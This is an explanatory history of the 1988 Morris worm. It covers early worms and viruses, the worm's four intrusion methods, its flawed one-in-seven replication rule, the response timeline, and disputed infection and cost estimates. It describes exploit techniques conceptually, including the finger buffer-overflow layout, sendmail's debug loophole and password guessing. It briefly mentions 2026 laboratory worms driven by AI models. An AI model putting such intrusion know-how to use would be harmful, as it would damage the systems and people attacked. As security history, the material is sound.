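# The Morris worm of 1988, the slow defence against self-propagating malware, and what it suggests about AI-driven worms

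## What is a computer worm, and where did the idea come from?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, without an attacker breaking into each one. The best-known early example is the Morris worm, which Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released on 2 November 1988. It reached thousands of machines on the early internet and disrupted work for many days, as Spafford recounts in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991). Emergency repairs took days, but the kinds of weakness it used stayed common for more than a decade, and large worm outbreaks occurred again between 1999 and 2004. In 2026 researchers built laboratory worms that use AI models to work out an attack on each new machine.

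### The vocabulary

Suppose every front door in a block of two hundred flats has the same model of lock, and a fault in the lock lets anyone open it with a stiff plastic card. The fault is like a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The card is like an exploit, the code or input that makes use of the flaw. Once the lockmaker learns of the fault, it can send out a metal plate to cover the gap. The plate is like a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability, and it protects only the doors it is fitted to. Until the lockmaker learns of the fault, no plate is available and the fault is a zero-day. The payload is whatever the intruder does after getting in.

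An intruder working by hand has to break into each computer separately. A worm breaks into one computer, copies itself there, and moves on to others while the copy does the same. If every copy breaks into one new computer an hour, one copy becomes two after an hour, four after two hours, and 256 after eight. A worm needs no payload to be a nuisance, since its copies take up memory and processing time.

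A computer virus, by contrast, is code that spreads by attaching itself to other programs or files. Suppose the residents lend each other cookery books, and someone slips into one a page that tells the cook to copy that page into every other book in the kitchen. Nothing happens until somebody cooks from the page, and it reaches another flat only when somebody lends a book. Better locks do little against it, because the residents carry the books in themselves.

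In 1988, people disagreed about whether to call Morris's program a worm or a virus. Newspapers called it a virus, as did the analysts Eichin and Rochlis, who argued that the infected "host" was the internet as a whole rather than each machine. Others objected to calling a destructive program a worm because the first programs called worms had done useful work. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, replied that intent and effect are often hard to judge, so the name should depend on how a program spreads. By his definition, a worm runs on its own, while a virus needs a host program.

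### Creeper and the Xerox worms

One of the first programs to move by itself through a network was Creeper, which Bob Thomas of the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote in 1971 for the ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew. According to *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982), Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another machine with the same operating system (Tenex), transfer itself there along with its files, and start running again. It was not strictly a worm, because it occupied only one machine at a time. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson then made a version that did qualify, because it sometimes left copies of itself behind. He also wrote Reaper, a program that moved through the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out. At most 28 ARPANET machines ran Tenex, and their operators had agreed to the experiment.

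The name "worm" came later, from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which a "tapeworm" program spreads through a continental computer network and nobody can kill it without destroying the network too. John Shoch and Jon Hupp, at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, had already begun experimenting with programs that moved between machines when a colleague pointed out the resemblance to Brunner's tapeworm.

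The Xerox worms were meant to put idle computers to work. The building had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, and at night most of them only tested their own memory. Each worm was made up of segments, which ran on separate machines and exchanged status messages. When one segment stopped responding, the others found a replacement. To add a machine, a segment queried one address after another until an Alto replied that it was idle. The segment then asked that Alto to restart over the network and load its new program from the segment, which the Alto did by its ordinary procedure. None of this involved a vulnerability, and nobody could force an Alto to restart from outside. Shoch and Hupp also left the code for writing to disks out of every worm, so that colleagues would not worry about their files. One worm was an alarm clock that telephoned people at the time they had chosen.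 Another displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and a third used as many as 120 machines to test the network's connections.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running to exercise the control mechanism. In the morning they found that dozens of Altos had crashed. If anyone restarted the memory test on one, it ran briefly before the worm loaded its program and crashed the machine again. They guessed, but could not confirm, that one copy had been corrupted in transit and could not start properly, so the worm stayed short of segments and kept trying new machines. Some of the Altos were behind locked doors, but the researchers had worried about something like this and built in an emergency stop, a special packet that made every segment halt. They sent it and the worm stopped, leaving "100 dead machines scattered around the building."

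They later found more ordinary ways for a worm to outgrow its limit. If a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable and someone unplugs the repeater between them, each segment loses contact with the other and starts a new segment to replace it. When the repeater is plugged back in, the network has two worms. More checks helped, as did a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shut down a worm that grew too large. After that the worms ran without trouble, one for more than a month.

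The Xerox worm was written by well-meaning programmers and had permission to run on every machine it used, but it still took down most of the computers in a building because the rule meant to limit its growth failed. The programmers could stop it easily only because they had prepared a stop packet in advance. The Morris worm of 1988 also did most of its visible damage because its growth control failed, and it had no stop packet.

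### Cohen's viruses

Spafford also traces the word virus to fiction, in stories by David Gerrold that were later collected in *When Harlie Was One*. In the stories, a program named VIRUS dials telephone numbers at random until it reaches another computer and copies itself there, which makes it a worm by the definitions above. Its inventor plans to sell the cure, VACCINE, but noise on a phone line alters VIRUS and the cure stops working.

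Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, gave the word "virus" its technical meaning. He had the idea for an experiment at a security seminar on 3 November 1983, and his adviser, Len Adleman, suggested the name. Neither man knew of Creeper or the other forerunners, according to WeLiveSecurity (2017). *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) reports that he wrote a virus for a shared Unix computer in eight hours, put it at the front of a new graphics program and advertised that program on the system's bulletin board. In each of the five trials it reports, he gained full rights over the system in under an hour; the average was under 30 minutes and the fastest took less than five. Even people who knew about the trial ran infected programs.

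Cohen triggered the infections by hand, and his virus did no damage. He deliberately used no software flaws, which makes the result more troubling because there was nothing to patch. A virus runs with the authority of whoever starts the program it is attached to, and sooner or later someone with full rights starts an infected program. The administrators responded by banning further security experiments on the machine, including Cohen's plan to add logging that could have tracked viruses.

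His best-known theoretical result is that no program can tell viruses from all other programs without error. The proof, which Cohen had set out in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), takes a few lines. Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D, which examines any program and outputs either "virus" or "not a virus". Then it is possible to write a program C that contains D, runs it on C itself, and acts on the output by this rule:

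C infects other programs if and only if D(C) = "not a virus".

If D outputs "virus", C infects nothing, so C is not a virus and D is wrong. If D outputs "not a virus", C infects other programs, so D is wrong in this case too. Therefore no D can be right about every program. The argument doesn't depend on how the copy travels, so it also applies to worms, with "copies itself to another machine" in place of "infects other programs".

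This result still allows for a detector that fails on C but is right about nearly every program anyone will ever run. Cohen noted that any particular virus is easy to catch. His sample virus marked infected files with the first line 1234567, and a check for that line would stop it until the virus's author changed the line to 123456. Defenders can also accept some false alarms and some misses. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) likewise concludes that the goal has to be methods that work well in practice, even if no method can work in theory.

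Cohen also analysed how viruses spread through sharing, though this part of his work has had less attention. If A shares programs with B, and B with C, a virus can get from A to C even if the two never share anything directly. The only policy he could prove safe for a general-purpose system was isolation, which defeats the purpose of a network. He also thought a system could not simply admit data and keep out programs, because whether information is data or a program depends on how it is interpreted. AI agents raise the same difficulty, since any text they read may act as an instruction.

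Few people thought this was urgent. Three years after his 1984 paper, Cohen asked the National Science Foundation for money to study countermeasures. He told Lemos (2003), in *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure*, that the agency refused because the subject was not "of current interest". In January 1988 the Los Angeles Times, in *Does Your Computer Have a Virus?*, found experts divided. The software author Peter Norton compared the stories to urban legends, and Hewlett-Packard did not consider viruses a serious problem, although IBM had already had an outbreak by then.

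### The Christmas Tree program

In December 1987, users of IBM mainframes began receiving a file named CHRISTMA EXEC (the system cut file names at eight letters). Kaspersky says it was released on 9 December at a West German university and spread over a European academic network to IBM's internal one. *The CHRISTMA EXEC network worm* (Ducklin, 2022) explains that a comment at the top of the file told users that browsing it was "no fun at all" and that they should just type CHRISTMAS. Anyone who did so saw a Christmas tree made of asterisks. Meanwhile, the program read two files, NAMES and NETLOG, which listed the people and computers the user regularly contacted, and sent a copy of itself to all of them.

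The program spread when people ran the copies they received, without breaking into any computers. If, to take hypothetical figures, a typical user had 50 contacts and one recipient in ten ran the file, each run would lead to five more, and the fourth round alone would bring 625 runs. The harm came from the traffic this created, and the program deleted no data.

Accounts differ on how much harm the program did. An IBM spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that staff had trapped the file on 11 December, the same day they became aware of it, and that the slowed mail was "an inconvenience, really." According to Time, the IBM researcher Steve White recalled that the warning over the loudspeakers came too late and the mail system crashed. White later co-wrote a history of the episode with Capek, Chess and colleagues (2003). It classes the program as an early network worm, which fits because the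 program didn't attach itself to any other.

On 21 December 1987, Ross Patterson wrote to a mailing list on computer risks about whether the internet was similarly vulnerable. "Not to this one," he said, in a message quoted in Frantz's *Melissa won't be at the Mozilla.org party* (1999). He noted that the internet had few of the IBM systems on which the program ran and no good way to deliver an unrequested file in runnable form, and that address lists as handy as NAMES were rare on Unix. He added that one could write something similar in another language. He was right on each point, but his reasons applied to the way one program spread. Eleven months later, Morris's worm spread without users having to run a file, and it found many of its targets in lists that Unix machines kept for another purpose.

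### The internet in 1988

The internet is usually said to have had 60,000 computers that autumn. Spafford gives "over 60,000" and credits a talk by Mark Lottor in October 1988. *Internet Growth (1981-1991)* (Lottor, 1992) lists 56,000 for that month, up from 33,000 in July 1988 and 213 in August 1981. Lottor regarded his counts as minimums, so 60,000 is a fair round number. Part of the jump after July may be due to better counting, because Lottor's program could not collect complete data until around 1988.

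Most of these machines belonged to universities and research laboratories. *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses* (Los Angeles Times, July 1989) described the internet as the main network of American researchers, made up of more than 500 national, regional and local networks. No single organisation ran it, and each site looked after its own computers.

Many sites used Berkeley Unix, the University of California, Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, or a commercial system derived from it, so a method of breaking into one machine could work on many others. The machines also offered services to unknown callers. A mail program accepted connections from any other mail program, and a directory service called finger provided users' full names and showed whether they were logged in. Passwords were stored in encrypted form in a file that every user of the machine could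 read, so any user could encrypt a list of likely words and look for matches.

Users could also set up trust between machines. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an analysis from MIT, describes the .rhosts file, in which a user could list people on other computers who were allowed to log in to the user's account without a password. This saved researchers who worked on several machines a lot of typing. Spafford notes that intruders had abused the arrangement before, but sites kept it because it was convenient. The trust often ran in both directions, so a machine's list of trusted outside accounts was also a fair guide to which other machines would admit its own users.

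## How did the Morris worm work?

The Morris worm could break into a computer in four ways. Once in, it fetched a full copy of itself from the machine it had come from and began attacking others. It ran only on Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX and Sun Microsystems' Sun-3 computers, and only if they used Berkeley Unix or a system derived from it.

Programmers at several universities captured copies of the worm within hours and translated the machine code back into C, the language of most Unix software. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* (1989) draws on one such reconstruction, of more than 3,200 lines. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, compared three reconstructions and found that they differed only in minor details. One compiled into a program almost identical to the original. So there is little doubt about what the worm did, though its analysts disagreed about what its author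 intended.

The easiest way to follow it is to take a copy already running on one machine, A, and watch it infect another, B.

### Choosing a target

The copy on A first ran netstat, a standard program that lists the routes a machine uses to reach other networks. The output gave it the addresses of gateways, the machines that pass traffic between networks, and it attacked these first. It then attacked machines named in A's own files. One file, hosts.equiv, listed the machines whose users could log in to A without a password. Users' .forward files gave the addresses where they wanted their mail forwarded. The worm generated random addresses only when these targets ran out.

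The random part hardly worked. A bug made the routine give up whenever it was about to search a network that A was directly attached to. *With Microscope and Tweezers* reports that the MIT team, who ran the worm on their own test network, never saw it attack a random address. This made little difference to the worm's spread, because the files on a typical machine already named nearly all of its neighbours. In practice, the worm spread between machines whose users already had dealings with each other.

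Before some attacks, the worm briefly connected to the target's remote login service, telnet, to see whether the machine was worth trying. The test wrongly ruled out some vulnerable machines, including a mail server at MIT that did not offer telnet. It also left an error message in many logs, which later helped people work out when the first attacks happened.

### Trusted machines

The worm tried three methods against machine B in a fixed order and stopped at the first that worked. It began with rsh, the Berkeley command for opening a shell on another machine. A shell is the program that reads typed commands and runs them, so whoever has a shell on B can do anything allowed to the account it runs under.

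A computer's rsh service let in users from other computers it was set up to trust. The worm requested the account with the same name as the one it was using on the infected computer. Many sites, including Utah, had already blocked the simplest case of this attack by refusing remote shells to system accounts such as "daemon" and "nobody".

No software malfunctioned when the attack succeeded, because machine B was following the instructions in its own files. Eichin and Rochlis attribute the flaw to the design, which trusts a machine rather than a person, so an account is open to attack even when its owner isn't using it.

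### The finger service

If rsh failed, the worm tried to exploit a bug in the finger service. B's finger server was a very small program that read one line from the network, normally a user's name, passed it to another program that looked the user up, and sent back the answer. It set aside a 512-byte region of memory, called a buffer, for the line. It filled the buffer using gets, a standard C routine that keeps copying until the line ends, even if the line is longer than the buffer.

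Sending such a program too long a line causes a buffer overflow, in which the extra data spills into neighbouring memory and overwrites what was there. Often the program just crashes. Here the result was worse because the buffer was on the stack, where a program keeps the working data of the function it is running. Near that data, the computer also stores the return address, the point where the program should resume when the function finishes.

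Imagine a clerk who writes telephone messages in a notebook. Each page has room for 512 letters, and just below that space the clerk has pencilled a reminder of what to do after taking the message: "go back to page 40". One caller dictates 536 letters. The clerk writes them all down without checking whether they fit, and the last 24 cover the reminder. A caller who knows the page's layout can make those letters spell a new reminder, "go to the top of this page", where the clerk will find the caller's own instructions.

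The worm's request was 536 bytes long and had three parts:

| Position | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| First 400 bytes | VAX instructions that do nothing | A safe place to land if the new return address is slightly off |
| Rest of the 512-byte buffer | A short piece of VAX code | Starts a shell |
| Last 24 bytes, beyond the buffer | A false set of stack entries, including a return address | Sends the computer back into the buffer |

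When the server's main function finished, the computer read the false return address and jumped into the buffer. It ran through any do-nothing instructions until it reached the code that started a shell. The server's input and output were still joined to the network connection, so the worm on A could send commands to the shell.

The attack works only if the function returns. MIT had another small service, most of whose code came from the finger server, including the flaw. That program ended by exiting instead of returning, so the computer never used the overwritten return address and this kind of attack could not have worked.

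The attack succeeded only on VAX machines, although the Sun-3 server had the same bug. On a Sun the server crashed, because the code in the buffer consisted of VAX instructions and the false stack entries were in the order a VAX expects. Spafford asked three graduate students at Purdue to write a Sun version, and they had one in under three hours. He wondered whether the worm's author had devised the VAX attack himself. Seeley guessed instead that the author had the VAX source code to work from but not the Sun code.

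Experienced C programmers already knew that gets was dangerous, but they went on using it, and the draft of the new C standard still included it.

### The debug option in sendmail

The third method used sendmail, the program that handled mail on most Berkeley Unix machines. Sendmail could pass a message to a program instead of a mailbox, which is how automatic holiday replies worked. Only the recipient was supposed to be able to set this up, but in sendmail's debug mode, which was meant for testing, the sender could also name a program. Anyone who connected could turn this mode on by sending the word "debug".

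The worm connected to the target machine's mail program as if to deliver a message and switched on the program's debug mode. In place of a recipient, it gave a command that removed the message's header and passed the body to a shell. The body contained a short program and instructions to compile and run it.

Debug mode was available on so many machines because sendmail was notoriously hard to configure and administrators used the mode to test their settings. Many suppliers left it in, including Sun in the compiled version it sent to customers. Accounts of where the loophole came from differ. Seeley says somebody introduced it by accident while fixing earlier security bugs. The MIT analysis repeats a rumour that sendmail's author, Eric Allman, added it to get around the security on a machine he was using for tests. Allman told Seeley that it came from two features that were harmless separately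 but "deadly when combined".

The sendmail attack worked on Suns as well as VAXes, unlike the finger attack, but it was less dependable. After sending its message, the worm waited two minutes for the target machine to respond. Many busy sites processed their mail only every 30 to 90 minutes, so the program in the message usually ran too late to be useful. The worm made up for this by repeating the attack. One site at Utah received nearly 150 sendmail attacks in a day.

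### Fetching the main program

Whichever way the worm got in, it first sent the same 99-line C program, which the MIT team called the "grappling hook". This program's only function was to copy over the rest of the worm. The worm sent the program as source code and compiled it on the target machine, so the same code worked on both kinds of computer the worm could infect.

Morris may have arrived at this design by trial and error. Gene Myers of the National Computer Security Center studied the mail logs at Cornell and found tests of the sendmail attack from 19 October 1988. Myers believed that Morris tried to mail the machine code itself on 29 October, which could not work because the mail protocol carried only plain text. The grappling hook appeared on 2 November.

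The exchange between the two machines went as follows:

1. The worm on A opened a network port, chose a random number, and started the grappling hook on B with A's address, the port and the number.
2. The grappling hook deleted its own file from B, connected back to A and sent the number, which A checked.
3. A sent three files: the main program for the Sun-3, the main program for the VAX, and the source code of the grappling hook, which the new copy would need for its own attacks.
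4. The grappling hook turned itself into a shell that took its commands from A.
5. A had B assemble and start the Sun version. If that failed to run, it tried the VAX version.

The worm never checked what kind of machine B was. If B was neither a Sun-3 nor a VAX, the grappling hook often ran anyway, but both main programs then failed, so B lost only some processor time. Spafford reports that Ohio State University escaped completely because all its known machines were of other types. The code could have handled more kinds of computer with only an extra file for each, and Spafford was puzzled that Morris had not included any.

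### Hiding

The new copy on B took the name sh, the name of the ordinary Unix shell, so an administrator who listed the running programs would see what looked like one more shell. The copy read its files into memory, scrambled them and deleted them from the disk. It also turned off core dumps, the snapshots of memory that Unix saves when a program crashes, so that a bug would not leave evidence.

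About every three minutes, the worm started a duplicate of its own process and ended the original. This changed the process number and was meant to keep any single process from building up a suspicious amount of processor time. It did not always work, and staff at Purdue saw copies that had used more than 600 seconds.

Morris also disguised the text inside the program, such as the names of the files it opened, by flipping the same bits in every character. Students at MIT decoded it in an evening. Eichin and Rochlis were astonished that he had left the names of many of the program's internal routines readable, including "cracksome", which tried to crack passwords.

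One routine seems to have been a decoy. About one time in fifteen, it was supposed to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, but a programming error kept the byte from leaving the machine. Nobody found a program on the Berkeley computer to receive it. Seeley and Spafford both thought the routine might have been meant to throw suspicion on Berkeley.

### Guessing passwords

Once running on B, the worm began guessing the passwords of B's users. It encrypted each guess and compared the result with the entries in B's password file. It didn't try to log in with the guesses, so they didn't appear in B's security logs.

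The worm first guessed passwords using each user's details in the password file. For an account named "jsmith" belonging to Jane Smith, it would try no password, then "jsmith", "jsmithjsmith", "jane", "smith" and "htimsj". A survey of more than 100 password files had found that the account name and a few variations on it opened between 8 and 30 per cent of accounts. Robert H. Morris, a Unix security expert and the father of the worm's author, co-wrote the survey.

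The worm next guessed passwords from a built-in list of 432 words, including "password", "wizard", "einstein", "wombat" and "cayuga", the name of the lake beside Cornell. Seeley thought it likely that Morris had compiled the list by stealing password files and cracking them at home. The worm tried the words in random order so that two copies on one machine would rarely duplicate each other's work. It then tried the 24,474 words in the Unix spell-checking dictionary.

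Unix's designers had made password encryption slow on purpose, to discourage guessing. The worm had its own faster version. On Seeley's machine, the standard routine took 54 seconds to try one guess against all 271 accounts, and the worm's took less than six. The guessing was still slow because the worm spent most of its time waiting. It tried two words from its 432-word list in each round of about two and a half minutes, so the full list took at least nine hours. A whole dictionary would have taken about four weeks, and it is hard to believe that any copy survived that long.

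Once the worm had guessed a user's password, it looked in that user's .forward and .rhosts files for other computers where the same person had an account. It first tried the password on each one through rexec, a service that runs commands for anyone who supplies a valid name and password. This often worked, because people reused their passwords. If it failed, the worm used the password to run as that user on B and then connected to the other machine with rsh, which let it in if that machine trusted B or the user's account on B.

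These attacks needed no software flaw, and Seeley thought them much harder to prevent than the finger and sendmail attacks. A programmer could fix the finger server with a few lines of code, but stopping these attacks meant asking people to remember a different password for each machine and type it every time.

### The one-in-seven rule

Nothing described so far would have put much load on a computer. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit decision that upheld Morris's conviction, he wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. He knew that several copies on one machine would slow the machine down and reveal the worm, so he designed each new copy to check whether another was already there.

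One copy of the worm on each infected machine listened on a fixed port. A new copy checked for others by trying to connect to that port. If one answered, the two exchanged random numbers and added them, and whether the sum was odd or even determined which copy had to quit.

Morris saw that an administrator could defeat this check by writing a harmless program that listened on the same port and answered like a worm, which would make new copies shut themselves down. To get around this, he had one copy in seven ignore the check. The Second Circuit describes the rule as copying the worm onto a machine every seventh time the machine answered "yes". The reconstructed code differs slightly. The new copy was already running on the machine when it drew a random number, which gave it a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check and staying for good. Spafford calls such copies "immortal".

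A machine hit n times ends up with n/7 immortal copies on average. Morris expected administrators to shut each machine down every week or two, which would clear out any copies. A machine hit seven times between shutdowns would have had one extra copy, which might well have gone unnoticed.

Infected machines were hit far more often than that, partly because a new copy did not inherit its parent's list of machines already infected. Once B had a copy, that copy could attack A again, along with all the neighbours A had already infected.

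Copies that lost the draw also caused trouble because they did not quit at once. Each kept running until it had tried more than ten words from its list against every account. Seeley calculated that this took at least 15.5 minutes, during which the copy attacked at least eight machines.

Suppose 42 new copies arrive on a machine every hour. Six skip the check and stay. The other 36 each remain for at least 15.5 minutes, whether they win or lose, so about nine are present at any moment (36 × 15.5/60 = 9.3).

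| Time since the first hit | Immortal copies | Others still running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 2 hours | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| 4 hours | 24 | 9 | 33 |

Making fewer copies immortal would not have been enough to fix the design. At one in 700 instead of one in seven, almost no copies would have been immortal, but about 11 others would still have been running at any time and attacking other machines. If only a quarter of the eight attacks by a copy that lost the draw had succeeded, it would have left two new copies before it quit, and each of those could have done the same. The total would have kept growing even if every copy had lost the draw.

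The table also understates how quickly copies built up, because it assumes they arrived at a steady rate, whereas neighbouring machines sent out more attacks as they filled up with copies. *With Microscope and Tweezers* traces faults in the check itself. If several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of each other, none found another listening, and all of them tried to take over the port. One succeeded, and the others gave up on the check, so they accidentally became unable to quit. The same could happen on a machine so overloaded that replies came too late, so overload produced more of these copies.

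The worm quickly overloaded the main computer science machine at the University of Utah. Seeley reports that the machine's load average, the average number of jobs running or waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of the evening. It reached 5 about half an hour after infection and 16 after 72 minutes. Five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 active processes and nobody could use it. An administrator, Jeff Forys, killed all the copies of the worm, but within 21 minutes new ones had pushed the load to 27, probably because the department's Sun machines had been infected in the meantime.

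The analysts disagreed about whether this was a mistake. Seeley thought the growth control might be weak by design, a compromise between spreading fast and staying hidden. Spafford argued that an author who didn't care about growth would not have written a control at all, and that the worm's author had not understood how it would spread. The court's account fits Spafford's reading better. According to the court, Morris underestimated how often copies would meet, and he chose the one-in-seven rule because he feared false answers, as Spafford had guessed in 1988. Spafford also thought the whole program was mediocre, with many errors that a careful programmer would have caught.

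### What the worm did not do

The worm deleted only files it had brought with it, changed no existing programs, and left behind no code set to run later. It did not send the passwords it guessed to Morris or to other copies of itself, and it did not use the special privileges of an administrator's account, even if it guessed that account's password.

The worm did its damage by overloading machines. Its copies filled the tables Unix uses to track running programs and open files, so users' own programs failed. Some machines crashed because running so close to their limits triggered bugs nobody had seen before. Another mistake in the worm left files behind whenever the target machine took more than 30 seconds to compile it, and one machine at Utah collected 86 sets of these files in five and a half hours.

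For the first day or so, administrators of infected machines could not tell whether the worm was also altering data, and frightened managers at one institution had every disk that had been online wiped. In December, Spafford still thought it possible, though very unlikely, that an attacker had released a harmless worm everywhere and a harmful one against a few chosen targets. Nobody would have noticed, because nobody had systematically compared the copies captured at different sites.

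## What did the worm do in November 1988, and who responded?

The worm's first recorded run was at Cornell at about 5 p.m. on Wednesday 2 November 1988, and by Friday evening administrators had removed it from most sites. The times below are Eastern, and Spafford warned that some are approximate because computer clocks drifted and machines crashed.

### Wednesday night

Mail logs at Cornell show the worm starting at 5:01 p.m. and reaching a second Cornell machine three minutes later, which may have been a last test. The Second Circuit found that Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. A Cornell commission put the release shortly after 7:26 p.m., according to *a nice summary of the Cornell report* (comer, 1989), a Usenet copy of an article from the university's newspaper. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem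 Meeting* (1988) reports that a machine in Pittsburgh infected one at the RAND Corporation at 6:30, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's time.

The worm had reached Stanford by 9 p.m. It got into a gateway at Berkeley at 10:04, and Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley soon noticed the unusual load there. It reached Princeton, Maryland, the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory and Utah before midnight. Princeton's main computer reached a load average of 68 early on Thursday and crashed.

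Many people mistook the worm for a local fault. At MIT's Media Lab, Pascal Chesnais and his colleagues killed some odd processes and went out for dinner. When they realised that the program was arriving by mail, they cut the lab off from the campus network. At 3:10 a.m. Chesnais posted a notice that the lab would refuse outside mail until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email". At 7:30 that morning, Spafford blamed a recurring hardware problem for Purdue's slow machines and asked for a restart.

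The Berkeley group had identified the sendmail and rsh attacks by 11:40 p.m. and started turning off network services. At 2:28 a.m. Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center told a mailing list of network specialists, "We are under attack." The National Computer Security Center lists his message at 11:28 p.m., probably because somebody mistook Pacific time for Eastern time.

### The anonymous warning

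Meanwhile, Morris had discovered that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected. He telephoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous message to the same mailing list at 3:34 a.m. It began, "There may be a virus loose on the internet," and gave three precautions: turn off or repair the finger server, compile sendmail without its debug command, and turn off rexec. Sudduth did not mention rsh, but his advice on finger would have saved other people most of a day's work.

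The message reached almost nobody in time. It went through a relay computer whose mail program was down for much of the crisis. *With Microscope and Tweezers* gives the delay before it reached MIT as 26 hours, but the mail headers printed alongside show a delay of about 50 hours. The relay received the message at 3:47 a.m. on Thursday, a computer in California received it at 2:23 a.m. on Saturday, and MIT received it at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday. The published figure therefore seems to be a day too short. By the time the message reached MIT, most sites had got rid of the worm.

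### Fixes and disconnections

Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted the first fix at 5:58 a.m. on Thursday, 13 hours after the first run at Cornell. He explained how to disable sendmail's debug command and suggested renaming the C compiler and the linker, which the worm needed to build itself on a new machine. His first patch was flawed because sending sendmail an empty line would still switch debug mode on. He corrected this at 11:12.

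The sendmail patch did not block the worm's attack through finger. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory installed the patch on a VAX at about 6 a.m. and reconnected the machine as a test, and the worm came back. Ed Wang at Berkeley worked out the finger attack at around 8 a.m. and mailed an explanation to Karels, who did not read it until the crisis was over. At about 6 p.m. Ron Hoffmann at MIT noticed the worm running on a machine with debug mode off, under the user name "nobody", which finger was the only network service to use. His colleague Bill Sommerfeld guessed that the worm was overflowing a buffer, and tested the idea with a harmless exploit that made the server send back the word "Bozo!". Two people at Purdue also worked out the attack that evening, but a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the university.

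Bostic posted a repaired finger server at 10:18 p.m. (Spafford gives 7:19, which is Pacific time). The files arrived corrupted, and many sites had no good copy until Friday. By then, Purdue had found a simpler defence. Creating a directory named "sh" in the folder where the worm assembled itself stopped the worm from writing its program to a file of that name.

Other sites went offline. Two graduate students at MIT powered off their laboratory's network equipment, though MIT as a whole never disconnected. SRI International, a research institute in California, shut down more than 120 machines. The Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between the ARPANET and Milnet, the military's unclassified network, from 11:30 a.m. on Thursday until 11 a.m. on Friday.

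Disconnecting protected a clean machine, but it also cut off news of the fixes, which travelled over the same network as the worm. Sites that turned off only their mail fared worst, because they lost that news while the worm could still get in through finger or rexec. Harvard researchers complained that they could not reach people at disconnected sites. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert in its computer security centre, received conflicting instructions, and did not see a first patch until Thursday evening. The little coordination there was came largely from a mailing list called phage, which Spafford set up at Purdue.

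The team at MIT finished translating the worm back into C at 5 a.m. on Friday, and the Berkeley team finished four hours later. Both kept their code private because anyone could have added a destructive line and released the worm again. They were willing to publish descriptions of how it worked, since recreating it from a description would take far more skill. The next week Rich Kulawiec at Purdue posted a listing of the worm's raw machine instructions, which was much harder to use than the C code. The National Computer Security Center pressed the university, up to its president, until someone deleted the file. The MIT analysts thought this was pointless because any infected site could easily have produced the same listing.

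On Friday evening the worm was "pretty much eliminated", according to Clifford Stoll, a researcher at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics. A machine the Army laboratory had set out as bait still caught a copy at 12:30 a.m.

The same evening, John Markoff of the New York Times told Spafford that he knew who had written the worm. According to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018), a friend of the worm's author had been talking to the paper and accidentally called him by his initials, RTM. The Times named Morris on Saturday.

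### How many machines?

The worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 computers, or 10 per cent of the internet. The figure comes from a television interview that James Bruce, MIT's vice president for information systems, and Jeff Schiller, who managed its network, gave to a Boston news crew on Thursday evening. They said that the internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, a paper by Schiller's colleagues, calls the 10 per cent "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet and got 6,000. Some explained the calculation, while others reported that the worm had hit "at least" that many computers.

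The estimate holds only if the guess about MIT was right and MIT was typical, but infection rates varied widely between sites. The worm attacked the University of Pennsylvania 210 times in 12 hours and found no susceptible machine. At SRI it infected between a third and a half of the machines in one centre. According to a message from Stanford, it reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines.

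Nobody was responsible for counting infected machines, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found no official estimate when it looked into the worm. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) gives a lower figure of 1,000 to 3,000, from a Harvard researcher who had queried users over the network. This was apparently Stoll, who also estimated that the worm had infected about 1,000 machines by 4 a.m. on Thursday, so the two figures do not independently support each other. If the Stanford message is accurate, there were more than 1,250 infections on that campus alone, which makes the bottom of his range doubtful. Cornell's commission could not confirm the figure of 6,000 and concluded only that the number was "surely in the thousands".

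This evidence supports little more than a rough total in the low thousands of machines, or about 2 to 10 per cent of the internet. Despite the doubts, Toohey (2025) still presents the 10 per cent guess as fact in *The Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet in 1988*.

### What did it cost?

Published estimates of the total cost run from $100,000 to $96 million, a factor of nearly a thousand.

| Estimate | Who made it | What it covers |
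|---|---|---|
| $72,500 | NASA's Ames Research Center | Its own losses, mostly staff time |
| $100,000 | Lawrence Livermore | Its own losses, mostly staff time |
| $200 to more than $53,000 | Cited by the Second Circuit | Dealing with the worm at each site |
| $100,000 to $10 million | The Harvard researcher quoted by GAO | Total losses |
| About $96 million | A computer security industry association | Total damage |

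The lowest total cannot be right, because Ames and Livermore alone reported $172,500 between them. The highest is hard to believe. Even if 6,000 machines were infected, it works out at $16,000 per machine, and the worm destroyed no data. At $53,000 a site, it would take about 1,800 sites to reach that total, more than three for every network on the internet. Cornell's commission called the highest total "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving".

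Most of the harm was lost staff time, which depended more on how thoroughly a site checked its machines than on how many the worm had infected. The Army laboratory spent an estimated 500 hours on the episode, though the worm had attacked only one or two of its computers. SRI's Computer Science Laboratory estimated that it spent three hours.

### Why did Morris do it?

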